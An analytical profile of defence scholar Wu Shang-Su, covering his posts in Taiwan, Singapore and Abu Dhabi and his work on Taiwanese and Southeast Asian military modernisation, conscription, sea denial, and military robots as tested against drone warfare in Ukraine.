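# Wu Shang-Su: career and research in defence studies

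## Education and posts: what staff pages and bylines show

Wu Shang-Su is a scholar of defence policy who trained in Taiwan and Australia and spent more than seven years at a think tank in Singapore. He is now an assistant professor and research coordinator in the Homeland Security Program at Rabdan Academy, a college for security, defence and emergency studies in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. He writes mostly about the armed forces of Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and sometimes about railways as an instrument of foreign policy. Wu is his family name, but English-language journals and magazines often print it last, as Shang-su Wu.

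Public information about Wu's career comes from staff pages, contributor notes in journals, and the line or two that magazines print under an article. These sources give little detail, and some are out of date, but enough of them carry a date to establish most of the sequence of his career.

### RSIS and its programmes

The Singapore think tank was the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), which is also a graduate school within Nanyang Technological University. It grew out of the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), which Tony Tan, then Singapore's deputy prime minister and defence minister, established in July 1996. RSIS opened on 1 January 2007, according to its *Welcome Message*. It took over the teaching, and IDSS continued within it as a research institute. *About the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS)*, also from RSIS, describes the institute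 as the oldest and largest of the school's five research centres, with ten programmes.

Three of those programmes are linked to Wu. The Military Studies Programme dates from 2012 and teaches officers of the Singapore Armed Forces, from cadets to master's students at the staff college, according to RSIS's *Military Studies Programme*. The Military Transformations Programme dates from 2003 and studies what happens when armed forces adopt disruptive technologies. RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme* lists artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and quantum technology among its subjects. The Regional Security Architecture Programme is named after the alliances, treaties and forums through which states in a region manage their security. On Think Tanks, a directory of think tanks, groups it with the IDSS programmes on China, South Asia and the United States, and puts Military Studies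 and Military Transformations in a separate military cluster.

### Taipei, Sydney and Taipei again

According to Rabdan Academy's current Arabic staff page, *شانغ-سو وو*, Wu has a master's in political science, specialising in international relations, from National Taiwan University in Taipei (2004–7) and a doctorate in politics and international relations from the University of New South Wales in Sydney (2008–12). An older English page from the academy, *Dr. Shang-Su Wu*, lists the same degrees and years. Neither page mentions a first degree. The contributor notes of the *International Journal of China Studies* (2014), a University of Malaya journal that published an article of his that April, list an undergraduate degree from the same political science department at National Taiwan University as his master's. They give no years for either degree.

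Wu was still a PhD candidate in Sydney when the website E-International Relations published his *Nuclear Disaster in Taiwan* on 4 September 2012. He was writing a thesis comparing the defence policies of Singapore and Taiwan, which is also the subject of his first book (2016). The byline fits the dates of his time in Sydney, and if Rabdan's end date is right, he finished his PhD in the last four months of 2012.

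The record after that is patchy. At some point before he joined RSIS, Wu taught at Taiwan's National Defence University and worked in the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament. Both posts appear in the author note to *Taiwan's Defence*, his 2014 commentary on Taiwan's troubled attempt to replace conscripts with volunteers. The note in his 2016 book, *The Defence Capabilities of Small States*, mentions only the parliament. His biography on Policy Forum, a website that ran two of his articles on Kazakhstan's railways, mentions only the university. The two Rabdan pages and his biography at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank that also publishes him, omit both. No source gives dates or a job title for either post, so it is unclear whether he held a lectureship or taught a single course, or whether he worked for a legislator or for the parliament's own staff.

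According to the book's author note, he went to work at the Legislative Yuan after his doctorate. He was still a doctoral candidate in September 2012 and had an RSIS byline by March 2014, so the parliamentary job lasted about a year and a half at most. His teaching is harder to date and could belong to the same period or to the gap between his master's and his departure for Sydney.

The biographies from Policy Forum, the Lowy Institute and the older Rabdan page are not independent sources, because they share a sentence listing where Wu has published, with the same six outlets in the same order, from *Asian Survey* to *East Asia Forum*. Presumably he wrote the paragraph himself and sent it to each of them, changing the employer when he moved, as most academics do. Where the biographies agree, they may therefore be repeating his own account. Where one omits a post, the most likely reason is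 a word limit. None of this is a reason to doubt that he held the two Taiwan posts, but the evidence for them is probably his own statement, made at most three times.

### Singapore, and the question of the programme

The March 2014 commentary has the earliest dated byline that explicitly places Wu at RSIS, but he had probably arrived some months before, and autumn 2013 is the best guess. RSIS's catalogue of articles published elsewhere includes Wu's *Typhoon Haiyan and the Philippine Military* (2013), which The Diplomat ran on 25 November 2013, and Wu and Chan's *Beijing priming itself as a norm-maker* (2013), which The Straits Times ran on 6 December. These entries do not settle the matter, because a school might well add a new recruit's earlier articles to its catalogue. Wu's publication list at Rabdan Academy also supports an autumn arrival. It has no short pieces for nearly fifteen months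 after the September 2012 article, then three between 25 November and 25 December 2013, and a steady flow after that. This pattern roughly fits someone who had just started a job that involves writing commentary.

The evidence that carries dates suggests that Wu did not join the Military Transformations programme at RSIS, although he is sometimes placed there. His article about military robots makes this easy to believe. The distinction matters because membership in that programme would suggest that RSIS employed him as a specialist in new military technology.

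Wu's byline in March 2014 placed him in the Military Studies Programme, as did his byline on *A Possible Nuclear Disaster in Taiwan*, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs published that August. *Pokemon Warfare*, his 2015 article on robots for The Diplomat, lists him as a research fellow in Military Studies, although a Military Transformations byline would be least surprising on that article. The author note to the 2016 book gives the same affiliation with Military Studies.

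The most telling item is a news story that places Wu and Richard Bitzinger in different RSIS programmes on the same day. RSIS logged the story, about decrepit military equipment in Asia, on 2 June 2016 as *Rusty Ships and Unused Aircraft Carriers* (2016). Its writer quoted Wu, of the Military Studies Programme, on a Philippine frigate launched in 1943 whose weapons had barely changed since, and Bitzinger, coordinator of the Military Transformations Programme, on the short working life of a Chinese jet engine.

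Wu later moved to the Regional Security Architecture Programme. RSIS listed him as a research fellow there on a page last updated on 25 June 2021, which noted that Asian Military Review had quoted him, so he moved at some point in the five years after June 2016. Policy Forum's undated biography, which also places him in that programme, may narrow the range a little. It lists *Contemporary Southeast Asia* among the journals that had published him, and his only article there on Rabdan's list came out in 2018, which suggests the biography was written that year or later. His second and last listed piece for Policy Forum appeared in March 2019. If he supplied the biography with that piece, he had changed programmes by then, but the site could equally have updated it later.

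No dated page places Wu in the Military Transformations Programme. RSIS's undated page *Southeast Asian Military Modernisation after the Cold War*, which might have done so, lists him as a research fellow at IDSS and names no programme. The page describes a research project whose title he later reused, almost unchanged, for his second book. A short period in Military Transformations between 2016 and 2021, or informal help to colleagues there, cannot be ruled out, but no evidence supports either. His absence from the programme's current staff list is not evidence either way, because he has left the school.

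Wu did not lead the programme either. Richard Bitzinger headed it from 2012 to 2018, according to *Richard Bitzinger*, a biography from ORCA, an Asian affairs research group. Michael Raska was coordinator by April 2019, according to his byline on *Singapore's Approach to Military Modernization* (2019). RSIS's *Michael Raska* indicates that he is still in the programme as an assistant professor, and RSIS now lists Manoj Harjani as coordinator. It is unclear how Wu's name became attached to the programme, but the two military programmes have similar names and belong to the same cluster, which may be the whole explanation.

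### Abu Dhabi and Tokyo

Wu's departure from Singapore is harder to date than his arrival. The RSIS page of June 2021 is the last dated evidence of him there, but a web editor can keep using an old affiliation for weeks after someone has left. The publication list on Rabdan's older English staff page ends with an article of 4 June 2021, and the next item on the newer Arabic page is from 23 February 2022. If Wu updated his list when he took the job at Rabdan, he started in the second half of 2021 or very early in 2022.

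That date range is only probable, because the lists are incomplete. An article on India's military that appears under his name at the Lowy Institute is missing even from the newer Rabdan page. The earliest firmly dated biography that places him at Rabdan is the author note to Wu (2023), in the *Journal of Strategic Security*.

Contributor profiles are not reliable evidence of when Wu moved from RSIS to Rabdan. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dr Shang-su Wu* still lists him as a research fellow in Singapore, years after he left. *Wu Shang-Su*, on the Southeast Asian affairs website Fulcrum, describes him as a Rabdan professor, formerly of the Regional Security Architecture Programme. Below that it lists two articles, the earlier of which appeared on 4 June 2021, when RSIS still counted him as staff. Someone evidently updated the profile after he changed jobs, so a reader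 who used it to date the move would put it too early. A byline printed with an article on a known day is much better evidence, though only for that day.

The Arabic page lists him as a senior researcher and assistant professor, and as research coordinator for the Homeland Security Program. The page is undated, but its publication list runs to 2024, the year his second book came out. *Shang-Su Wu*, a biography in the Asia-Pacific Journal, mentions that book and also lists him as an assistant professor at the academy.

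His teaching seems to have changed since he arrived, from defence policies and case studies on the older staff page to border security, transport security and academic writing on the current one. Those are subjects one would expect in a homeland security department, and transport security is at least close to his interest in railways. His stated research interests have hardly changed and still include the security of small states, military modernisation, Taiwan, deterrence and nuclear disaster, which was the subject of the 2012 article from his student days.

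Wu also has a member page in Japanese, *Shang-Su WU*, at ROLES, a research project at the University of Tokyo. It lists his fields as military modernisation, railways in international politics, and the security of East and Southeast Asia. Rabdan is the only current employer listed, and RSIS is the previous one, so his place in ROLES looks like membership of a research network and not a second job. The page's publication list stops at 2021, although Rabdan records five journal articles for 2023 and 2024, so it probably dates from soon after his move to the Gulf.

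## Research on small states, Taiwan and Southeast Asian armed forces

Wu mostly studies weaker states. He looks at which weapons they own, what strategy those weapons suit, and whether that strategy would work against a much stronger neighbour. He usually examines one country at a time, using published counts of its equipment. In his first book, he instead compares two countries and explains the contrast between them largely through politics.

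### Singapore and Taiwan

In *The Defence Capabilities of Small States*, Wu compares two islands that both started with territory that was hard to defend, an unsettled idea of what the state was, and weak defence institutions. Neither could change its geography, so both governments concentrated on nation building, economic growth and military strength, and did so under authoritarian rule during the Cold War.

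Singapore and Taiwan had different defence postures. Wu calls Singapore's pre-emptive, meaning it prepares to strike first if an attack looks imminent, and links it to defensive realism, the theory that states arm themselves for security rather than domination. He calls Taiwan's "passive deterrence with uncertainty". A state that deters passively tries to convince an enemy that an invasion would fail, without threatening to attack first.

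After the Cold War, Singapore, where one party has stayed dominant, continued to build its military strength and influence abroad, while Taiwan weakened politically and economically as China rose. In a later book chapter, *Taiwan's Armed Forces*, Wu traces Taiwan's difficulties to national identity. Some Taiwanese leaders lean towards unification with China and others towards independence, so strategy has shifted from one government to the next.

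Two cases cannot show how much of the difference comes from politics. China claims the whole of Taiwan, and Singapore faces no such claim. Wu (2023) points out in *Taiwan's security* that most countries that build submarines refuse to sell them to Taipei because of pressure from Beijing. Taiwan would have had a much harder time than Singapore even with an equally stable government.

### Southeast Asia: counting what armed forces keep

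Wu and Eddie Lim, then coordinator of the Military Studies Programme, argued in RSIS's *Ageing Arsenals in Southeast Asia* (2016) that governments in the region were buying a few advanced weapons and letting the rest of their equipment age. They saw this as unbalanced modernisation rather than the arms race that popular accounts often describe. Singapore and Brunei were the exceptions, because they spent heavily on small forces and managed the life of their equipment well.

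Some equipment elsewhere was very old. Indonesia still had armoured vehicles from its confrontation with Malaysia in the 1960s. Malaysia kept howitzers from the Emergency, its war against communist insurgents from 1948 to 1960, and Thailand kept light tanks from the Korean War years. Vietnam had bought modern fighters and submarines but no new land weapons since the Cold War. The Philippines and Cambodia mostly bought more of the same old designs, which kept units running but did not modernise them, and Laos bought almost nothing.

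Wu and Lim give several reasons. During the Cold War, countries in the region obtained weapons cheaply and seldom planned how to replace them. Afterwards, defence had to compete with schools and hospitals for money, and disputes at sea led governments to spend much of the defence budget on ships and aircraft. Tank failures were also less embarrassing, because a tank that breaks down just stops, perhaps on a remote training ground, while an aircraft that fails may crash and make the news.

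They expected the imbalance to restrain the region's governments, because a large invasion needs working land, sea and air forces. They also expected it to weaken those governments in negotiations with China. The point about invasion is convincing, but it does not rule out an arms race at sea, where several of these governments were buying the submarines and fighters that worry their neighbours.

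Wu's main contribution on Southeast Asia begins here. He argues that a study of military modernisation has to cover the old equipment that stays in service (retention) as well as purchases. A good example is the 1943 Philippine frigate he discussed with a reporter in 2016, a former US Navy destroyer according to the extract logged by RSIS. A list of recent purchases would omit it, and a simple count of warships would treat it as equal to a Singaporean frigate with modern missiles.

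In *The Weak Points in Vietnam's Military*, a 2017 article for The Diplomat, Wu distinguishes absolute obsolescence, which concerns whether equipment is ready to operate, from relative obsolescence, which concerns how it compares with a likely enemy's. The frigate was more or less adequate by the first measure, since it was still in service after 73 years, but it fell far short by the second. A ship with 1940s weapons can patrol, but it has little chance against a missile fired from beyond the horizon.

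In May 2013, after the Philippine Coast Guard killed a Taiwanese fisherman, Taiwan sent fighters, destroyers and frigates close to the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. The Philippines sent nothing to meet them. Wu thinks this was probably because its navy and air force were weak, although a government might also stay away to avoid a fight.

### Vietnam and sea denial

Wu has written about Vietnam more often than any other country in the region. In *Vietnam*, an article for The Pacific Review, Wu (2018) presents the country as a case of military obsolescence in developing countries. Obsolescence affects every armed force, but Wu is especially concerned with developing countries that lack a strong arms industry. In a piece for the Lowy Institute, Wu adds that even after three decades of impressive growth, Vietnam cannot afford to modernise its land and maritime forces together, and has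 chosen to put its maritime forces first.

Wu's *The Development of Vietnam's Sea-Denial Strategy* (2017) examines Vietnam's choice of sea denial in more detail than his other work on the region does. Sea denial means stopping an enemy from using an area of sea without controlling it oneself. Wu compares it with two alternatives. Sea control would need a large surface fleet, and even six to ten good warships would not match any one of China's three fleets, each of which had at least 20. A navy built to deal with pirates and smugglers would be affordable, but it could not fight if a clash with China escalated. The remaining option, sea denial, relies on submarines, missile boats, strike aircraft and coastal missiles, which can threaten expensive Chinese ships at a lower cost.

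He then tests the strategy in three kinds of conflict. In a scuffle between coast guards, submarines and fighter-bombers are of no use, because using them would turn it into a war. In a fight over an island or an exchange of fire, Vietnam might do well at first, but China could send reinforcements and wear it down. A distant blockade would be worse still, because Vietnam could not see far enough out to sea or reach the ships enforcing it.

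Much of Wu's pessimism comes from the numbers. Vietnam had 47 modern fighters in service or on order, while China had about four times as many in the neighbouring military region alone. Vietnam had six submarines, compared with 18 in China's South Sea Fleet. Vietnam's slow patrol aircraft would be easy to shoot down, so it might be unable to find targets for its long-range missiles. China had also bought many of the same Russian weapons earlier and knew how they worked.

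Even so, Wu thinks the purchases have some value. China would now need more ships and aircraft for any operation against Vietnam, which makes surprise harder, and if Vietnam can hold out for a while, the United States or another power has time to help. Wu (2014) had earlier judged the purchases inadequate for the strategy and doubted that they would achieve their goal. In 2017 he still thought they would probably fail in a long war, but he gave them more credit for making one less likely.

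Vietnam's official publications do not mention sea denial, so Wu infers the strategy from what the country bought. His main sources are *The Military Balance*, an annual survey of the world's armed forces from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and the arms transfers database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. These are good evidence of which weapons a country has, roughly how many, and how old they are, but weaker evidence of what its leaders intend. Vietnam had bought arms from Moscow for decades and might have chosen Russian submarines and missiles even without a sea denial strategy. It also bought frigates and patrol ships, which are less suited to sea denial, so Wu concludes that its leaders had other aims as well.

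The bigger difficulty is that the retention argument depends on facts that armed forces tend to keep secret. The published figures list 33 MiG-21 fighters in Vietnam's air force, but not how many can fly on a given day, how much their pilots train, or whether there are enough spare parts. Age is a rough substitute for this information, since a well-kept old aircraft may be more useful than a new one without spares. A case study like this also cannot show that deterrence worked, because outsiders do not know which operations China's leaders considered and dropped.

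Wu (2024), in *Military modernisation in Southeast Asia after the cold war*, applies the retention argument to ten countries, presumably the same ten discussed in the 2016 commentary. The book examines what each country acquired and kept, how the age of equipment affects readiness and capability, and how each country's strength compares with the threats it faces. An earlier RSIS project description adds the useful question of how a new weapon affects a country's existing forces. A first submarine, for instance, needs crews, maintenance and money that might otherwise go to transport aircraft. Studying ten countries makes it possible to look for regional patterns that Vietnam alone could not reveal, although the limits of the public data apply to all ten.

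### Taiwan: too few soldiers

In his work on Taiwan, Wu is as worried about personnel as about equipment. His 2014 RSIS commentary on the switch to a volunteer force used the defence ministry's report to parliament. In 2013 the ministry had met only 30% of its recruitment goal, and the rates were 4% in infantry units and 16% in armoured ones. Personnel costs had risen from 40% to 54% of a defence budget that had hardly grown, so the share left for maintenance, training and new weapons fell from 60% to 46%. The force still had some weapons from the Vietnam War and even the Second World War.

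Wu also objected on strategic grounds. NATO members that gave up conscription mostly did so in relatively peaceful times, and Taiwan cannot count on peace. He accepted that a year is too short to train a conscript fully, which is the best argument for a volunteer force, but he did not expect enough people to volunteer. The birth rate had been low since the 1980s, and scandals, including the death of a bullied corporal in 2013, had damaged the armed forces' reputation. Conscription was no more popular, for reasons that Wu (2016) says include poor training, obsolete equipment and easy ways of avoiding service. He warns that reform would take more than a few years.

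Wu argues for a large army partly because of the risk of infiltration. In RSIS's *Taiwan’s Continued Conscription* (2015), he notes that the ministry planned to cut the armed forces from 215,000 to at most 175,000, which would make its recruitment targets easier to meet. He feared that China could send soldiers disguised as tourists, students or business people to sabotage key sites before an invasion. Ground troops would then matter more than they usually do in defending an island, and there would be no time to call up reserves. Wu offers no evidence for his claim that it would not be surprising to find tens of thousands of Chinese soldiers among the three million annual visitors, though small groups of saboteurs are a reasonable worry.

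Events have only partly supported Wu's argument. The ministry completed the switch to volunteers and later claimed to have reached 90% of its recruitment goal. Wu replies that it gave no figures for the remaining gaps or the shortage of officers, and that it had reduced some combat units. At the end of 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and large Chinese exercises around the island, the government brought back one year of conscription. Wu had wanted this, but he doubts it will make much difference unless training improves.

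### Taiwan: inconsistent strategy

President Tsai Ing-wen, who took office in 2016, put more effort into weapons than her predecessor had. The navy's building programme alone was to last 23 years. Wu (2017), in *Holding the Status Quo?*, calls this a step in the right direction but "probably too little and inconsistent". He notes that most of the projects would take longer than a presidential term, that China's arms industry was moving faster and that, according to a news report he cites, 46% of junior officer posts were empty. The article's byline, from October 2017, still listed him in the Military Studies Programme. Wu (2018), in *Taiwan’s defense under the Tsai administration*, similarly concludes in the journal Asian Survey that the projects were unlikely to do much about Taiwan's military inferiority.

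The 2023 paper on civilian control goes further back to explain how elected leaders let Taiwan fall behind. It argues that they often put national identity and winning votes ahead of military need. Strategy changed with almost every president, and compulsory service kept shrinking under both main parties.

| President | Defence strategy | Compulsory service |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Teng-hui (1988–2000) | Defend the island in layers, without striking first | Two years, then 22 months |
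| Chen Shui-bian (2000–08) | Keep the fighting away from Taiwan, partly with missiles able to reach China | 22 months, then 14 |
| Ma Ying-jeou (2008–16) | Absorb an attack and defeat the invasion, without provoking China | One year, with a plan for four months of training |
| Tsai Ing-wen (2016–24) | Defend in layers, with more long-range missiles | Four months, then a return to one year |

Submarines are Wu's best example of the damage. The United States had agreed to sell them, a rare chance for Taiwan, and in 2004 the defence ministry asked for money to buy eight. Chen's opponents controlled parliament and repeatedly refused, citing the cost and the risk of corruption. Parliament approved the patrol aircraft and air-defence missiles from the same request after Chen's party lost power, but Taiwan never got the submarines. Wu claims only that the gap with China could have been narrower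 with them. That is easier to defend than a claim that Taiwan could have kept level, since China's growth would have outpaced almost any Taiwanese budget.

### Asymmetrical defence and drones

In *Taiwan's Asymmetrical Defense*, Wu (2023) concludes that Taiwan has no better choice than asymmetrical defence, in which a weaker side uses cheaper, mobile or hidden weapons against a stronger side's costly ships and aircraft. Wu argues that Taiwan can neither go back to matching China's forces with similar ones nor move to a people's war, in which the population at large fights the invader. American arms and Taiwan's own industry have meanwhile given it considerable means of sea denial.

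This is in some tension with his defence of conscription, which rests partly on the idea that trained citizens could prolong a war after a landing. He probably sees popular resistance as a supplement to missiles and not a strategy in itself, which would make the two positions consistent.

Wu warns that China could exploit Taiwan's weaknesses without defeating its missiles. In his paper on civilian control, he gives the example of natural gas, which generated 43% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023. The island stored only enough for 11 days, against an official goal of 24. A blockade could therefore put Taiwan under severe pressure before either side fired a shot. Wu wants Taiwan to deny China such options as well as improve its asymmetrical weapons.

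Ruling out the alternatives can show that a strategy is the best available, but not that it is good enough. In *D-Day versus Everyday*, Wang and Lin argue that asymmetry alone is insufficient. China also puts daily pressure on Taiwan by means short of war, and they argue that a force built too narrowly to stop an invasion may be bad at handling incursions and maintaining public confidence. They are not answering Wu, and he shares some of their concern about China's alternatives to invasion. But they point to a mixed force, an option that is easy to overlook when the choice is between symmetry, asymmetry and people's war.

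Drones have become central to this debate since Wu wrote. The discussion of asymmetrical weapons in his paper on civilian control covers missiles but not drones, although Tsai's government had begun an industrial policy for drones. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, urged Taiwan to fill the strait and the air above it with thousands of drones and other unmanned systems. This "hellscape" would extend sea denial by using large numbers of cheap machines for some of the tasks Wu assigns to missiles and submarines.

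Wu's account of Taiwanese politics may be more useful here than his list of weapons. He wrote in 2023 that no opposition majority had blocked defence spending since Chen's presidency, when one blocked spending on submarines. An opposition majority has since returned, and ChinaTalk describes the drone programme as running into a "brick wall" in parliament. It also reports shortages of talent, obstacles to testing, and Chinese firms that remain hard to replace in parts of the supply chain. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda are more hopeful about drones, which they think could raise an invader's losses and complicate its logistics. But they say this advantage depends on affordable purchases, production that can survive a war, and changes in how the forces fight.

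### Railways and diplomacy

Wu also studies how states use railways in their relations with one another, though he has written less on this than on armed forces. In addition to the articles on Kazakhstan's railways, he wrote a chapter on China's railway diplomacy for a 2021 research handbook on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of financing and building infrastructure abroad. He has kept this interest since moving to Abu Dhabi, and his author note in the Asia-Pacific Journal still lists railways alongside military modernisation and Taiwan.

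## Articles for general readers and his view of military robots

Wu has written far more for general readers than for other academics. Rabdan Academy's list of his publications has 87 short articles from 2012 to 2022, compared with 14 journal articles, eight book chapters and two books. The Diplomat, an online magazine on Asian affairs, ran 32 of the short articles. Nine appeared in RSIS Commentary, the school's series, six in the Lowy Institute's magazine The Interpreter, five in Australian Outlook and four in East Asia Forum. The rest went to newspapers such as The Jakarta Post, to defence websites, and to the daily papers that arms fairs produce.

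Judging by their titles, about a third of the short articles concern Taiwan. A little over a quarter concern the armed forces and security of Southeast Asia, and a little under a quarter railways and other transport links. The remaining 13 cover other subjects, such as cruise ships during the pandemic and China's aircraft carrier.

Wu published between nine and twelve short articles a year from 2014 to 2020, then four in 2021 and two in 2022. The list has none after that, although he kept publishing journal articles. His move to Abu Dhabi probably explains the drop, since think tanks expect their staff to write commentary and most universities do not.

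### The argument of "Pokemon Warfare"

Most of Wu's short articles are about one country and one purchase or policy, but *Pokemon Warfare*, which The Diplomat published on 16 August 2015, is about the future of war in general. The title refers to a Japanese cartoon in which people usually stay out of danger and send their "pocket monsters" to fight for them.

Wu starts with drones, which by 2015 had taken some air force personnel out of danger, although most soldiers still had to be where the fighting was. He expected robots to bring the same change to infantry. A soldier would control a robot remotely, or would only monitor it while it did some of the work automatically. Wu thought soldiers would be safer and perform better because they would not be under fire and would be less affected by heat and tiredness.

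He also expected robots to make recruitment easier. Armies could accept people who would fail the physical and psychological standards of the time, and cut much of their ground training. Experience with drones suggested to him that newcomers might even be preferable to veterans. Wu had written the year before about Taiwan's failure to fill its infantry units, a problem that robots could ease, though he does not mention Taiwan here. He thought that officers might resist this change but that political leaders could well overrule them, because recruits were scarce, training was expensive and the public would accept few casualties.

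His doubts begin with what ends a fight. When soldiers fought with swords and spears, they could continue until their will or strength gave out. Firearms made ammunition a further limit, although troops who ran out could still use bayonets and shovels. An army of robot operators that lost its robots might have nothing to fall back on, because its soldiers might be unfit or unwilling to fight in person, and their commanders might not trust them to try.

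Wu expected enemies to respond to military robots by attacking people instead, because destroying a few machines does not break anyone's will. A weak opponent would turn to terrorism and assassination, and would pretend to be innocent when it met a robot. A strong one could jam or hack the robots, build special weapons against them, or fire long-range missiles at the operators.

Wu concludes that military robots are probably unstoppable but that depending on them too much could erode a country's will to fight. He compares the possible result to the Vietnam War, which the United States failed to win despite far superior air and sea power.

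Wu allows one exception, writing that robots could remove human resolve from war if they were fully automated and commanded by an artificial intelligence. He gives this idea only part of a sentence and does not discuss whether such a force would follow its government's intentions or whether anyone could stop it. By his own reasoning, the exception also goes too far, because a country with a fully automated army would still have leaders and citizens whose will an enemy could try to break.

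### Whether an operator makes force harder to use

Wu thought that keeping a human operator would ease a popular worry that autonomous robots make violence easier to start. He had in mind the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. At its opening in July 2015, researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatories define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. They exclude remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions, so a robot under a soldier's direct control would fall outside the ban.

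However, the letter's argument about starting wars depends on casualties. Replacing soldiers with machines protects the owner's troops, which makes it easier to go to battle. The same is true of a robot controlled by a soldier hundreds of kilometres away. An operator does reduce a different danger, that a machine will open fire when nobody has decided that it should. But Wu does not answer the argument about casualties, although he provides its premise when he expects political leaders to favour robots because the public will accept few casualties.

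Later research suggests that the worry was partly right. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) draws on war games, survey experiments, and cases of American and Israeli drone operations. He argues that drones make leaders more willing to use force, so clashes become more frequent, but each clash is less likely to grow into a wider conflict. A government that loses a drone has no dead or captured pilot to avenge, and a drone attack offends the target's honour less. Drones can also gather intelligence that helps avoid a crisis.

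In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Gary Powers, an American pilot whom the Soviet Union shot down and captured in 1960. The incident led to a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev being cancelled. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone.

Lin-Greenberg's argument is mainly about crises short of war, so it may not apply to the robot infantry that Wu imagined. A government can much more easily ignore a drone that crosses its border than a force that occupies its territory. Lin-Greenberg also leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

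### The record in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of Wu's predictions. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainians and Australians, including front-line soldiers, drone makers and defence officials. Many of the interviewees work with drones and may overrate them, but the paper follows the war up to June 2026. Molloy estimates that drones inflict about 80% of battlefield casualties.

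Wu was right that remotely controlled machines would transform ground combat, but they have mostly been small, cheap aircraft. Drones cannot hold ground, so infantry still have to occupy it, now with drones above them. At night, heavy drones take over some dangerous work from soldiers by carrying loads of about 15 kilograms of ammunition, food and water to trenches that trucks cannot reach. An army that sends a $20,000 drone instead of a convoy risks only the drone, which saves lives in the way Wu expected.

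Wu's best prediction was that enemies would attack the operators. Molloy calls the drone operator "Target #1" and compares the job to that of radio operators in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Ground stations and antennas emit signals that an enemy can trace, so crews need to keep them away from the operator. But Wu imagined operators working calmly far from the battlefield, free from lethal threats, whereas Ukraine's short-range drone pilots have had to work near the front and hide.

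Operators of interceptor drones, which shoot down other drones, are starting to work at a safer distance. The first confirmed interception by remotely operated drones came during a Russian attack on the night of 24 March 2026. The following month, Ukraine's defence minister announced an expansion of the technology, which lets pilots work from Kyiv, Lviv or abroad.

The evidence on recruitment and training is mixed. One soldier told Molloy that flying drones had been a childhood hobby, which supports Wu's idea that armies could recruit people without much field experience. But flying a small attack drone through a window or into a trench takes skill. Interceptor pilots also have to learn to work with radar, and operators near the front need training in camouflage. Ukraine has created new military specialisms for drones and a separate branch of its armed forces to operate them. Wu may still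 prove right that operators need less physical fitness, but drones require new kinds of training, even if they reduce the need for older kinds.

Wu also predicted that enemies would find countermeasures, and they have, very quickly. In 2023 the drones' radio links mainly used 868 and 915 megahertz. As jamming spread, operators moved to frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio expert documented Russian drones that trailed a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine copied them a week later. Soldiers on both sides now have to destroy such drones physically, and Ukrainian troops have used shotguns.

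Jamming has also led to more autonomous drones, which weakens Wu's case for the human operator as a safeguard. Some drones now guide themselves over the last part of their flight, so they can still hit a target after losing contact with the pilot. One operator told Molloy that manufacturers were trying to build fully autonomous interceptors but had not yet succeeded. Wu predicted that enemies would attack the connection between operator and robot, but he did not consider that armies might respond by giving the operator less to do.

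His fear that an army could not fight on after losing its robots is harder to test. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so each one is expendable, like a shell. An interruption in supply is a greater danger, because Ukraine makes most of its own drones but depends heavily on China for parts such as magnets, motors and processors.

Bad weather can also make drones useless for a time. In November 2025, dense fog hindered Ukrainian drones around Pokrovsk for several days, and Russia attacked with a column of vehicles that drones would normally have destroyed. This supports Wu's point that depending on robots is risky, but it does not show that soldiers lose the will to fight without them.

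In Molloy's interviews, the clearest damage to morale is among troops under attack. Fibre-optic drones can follow soldiers down stairs and into basements, and one interviewee described the psychological effect of having nowhere safe left to rest. Wu worried about the will of soldiers who operate robots but did not discuss the will of those who face them.

Attacks on targets behind the front have also become common. Russia sends long-range drones against cities and power stations, and Ukraine sends them against oil refineries. This fits Wu's forecast only loosely, because he expected such attacks to be a way to get around an enemy's robots, but both countries use robots to carry them out.

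### Other writing on technology

Wu's other articles on technology have little to do with robots. In *Undersea Surveillance*, a 2019 article for the Center for International Maritime Security, Wu suggests that Southeast Asian navies could deter foreign powers by tracking their submarines. The foreign power would get a clear but private warning, and neither government would have much reason to publicise it. He discusses sonar, helicopters and patrol aircraft in some detail, but not autonomy or AI.

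In *Policy Ramifications of Industry 4.0*, Tan Teck Boon and Wu (2018) consider how AI, self-driving vehicles and internet-connected devices would affect Singapore. In the text on the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's website (2018), they call AI "potentially an existential threat to mankind", the most alarming statement about AI under Wu's name. They are concerned that a handful of Silicon Valley companies largely control it. They do not explain how AI might threaten humanity, and Tan, whose name comes first, may have written the sentence.

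Much of the article is optimistic. Tan and Wu expect intelligent robots to relieve Singapore's labour shortage and help older people who want to keep working. They also think shared self-driving cars could reduce the number of vehicles by two-thirds. They worry about insecure devices and about criminals and terrorists gaining access to advanced technology. They advise the government to stay nimble, plan comprehensively and learn more about the changes ahead, but they propose no rules for AI companies. The article summarises an RSIS policy report from the previous month, *Public Policy Implications of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Singapore* (2017).

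In 2019, Wu and Gulizar Haciyakupoglu wrote an article for the Lowy Institute about China's social credit system, which rewards and penalises citizens according to a score. They warn that wealthy people may find it easier to earn high scores, that a black market sells ways to raise them, and that unclear criteria may reduce public trust. Their concerns are about a government's use of data, and they do not discuss AI.

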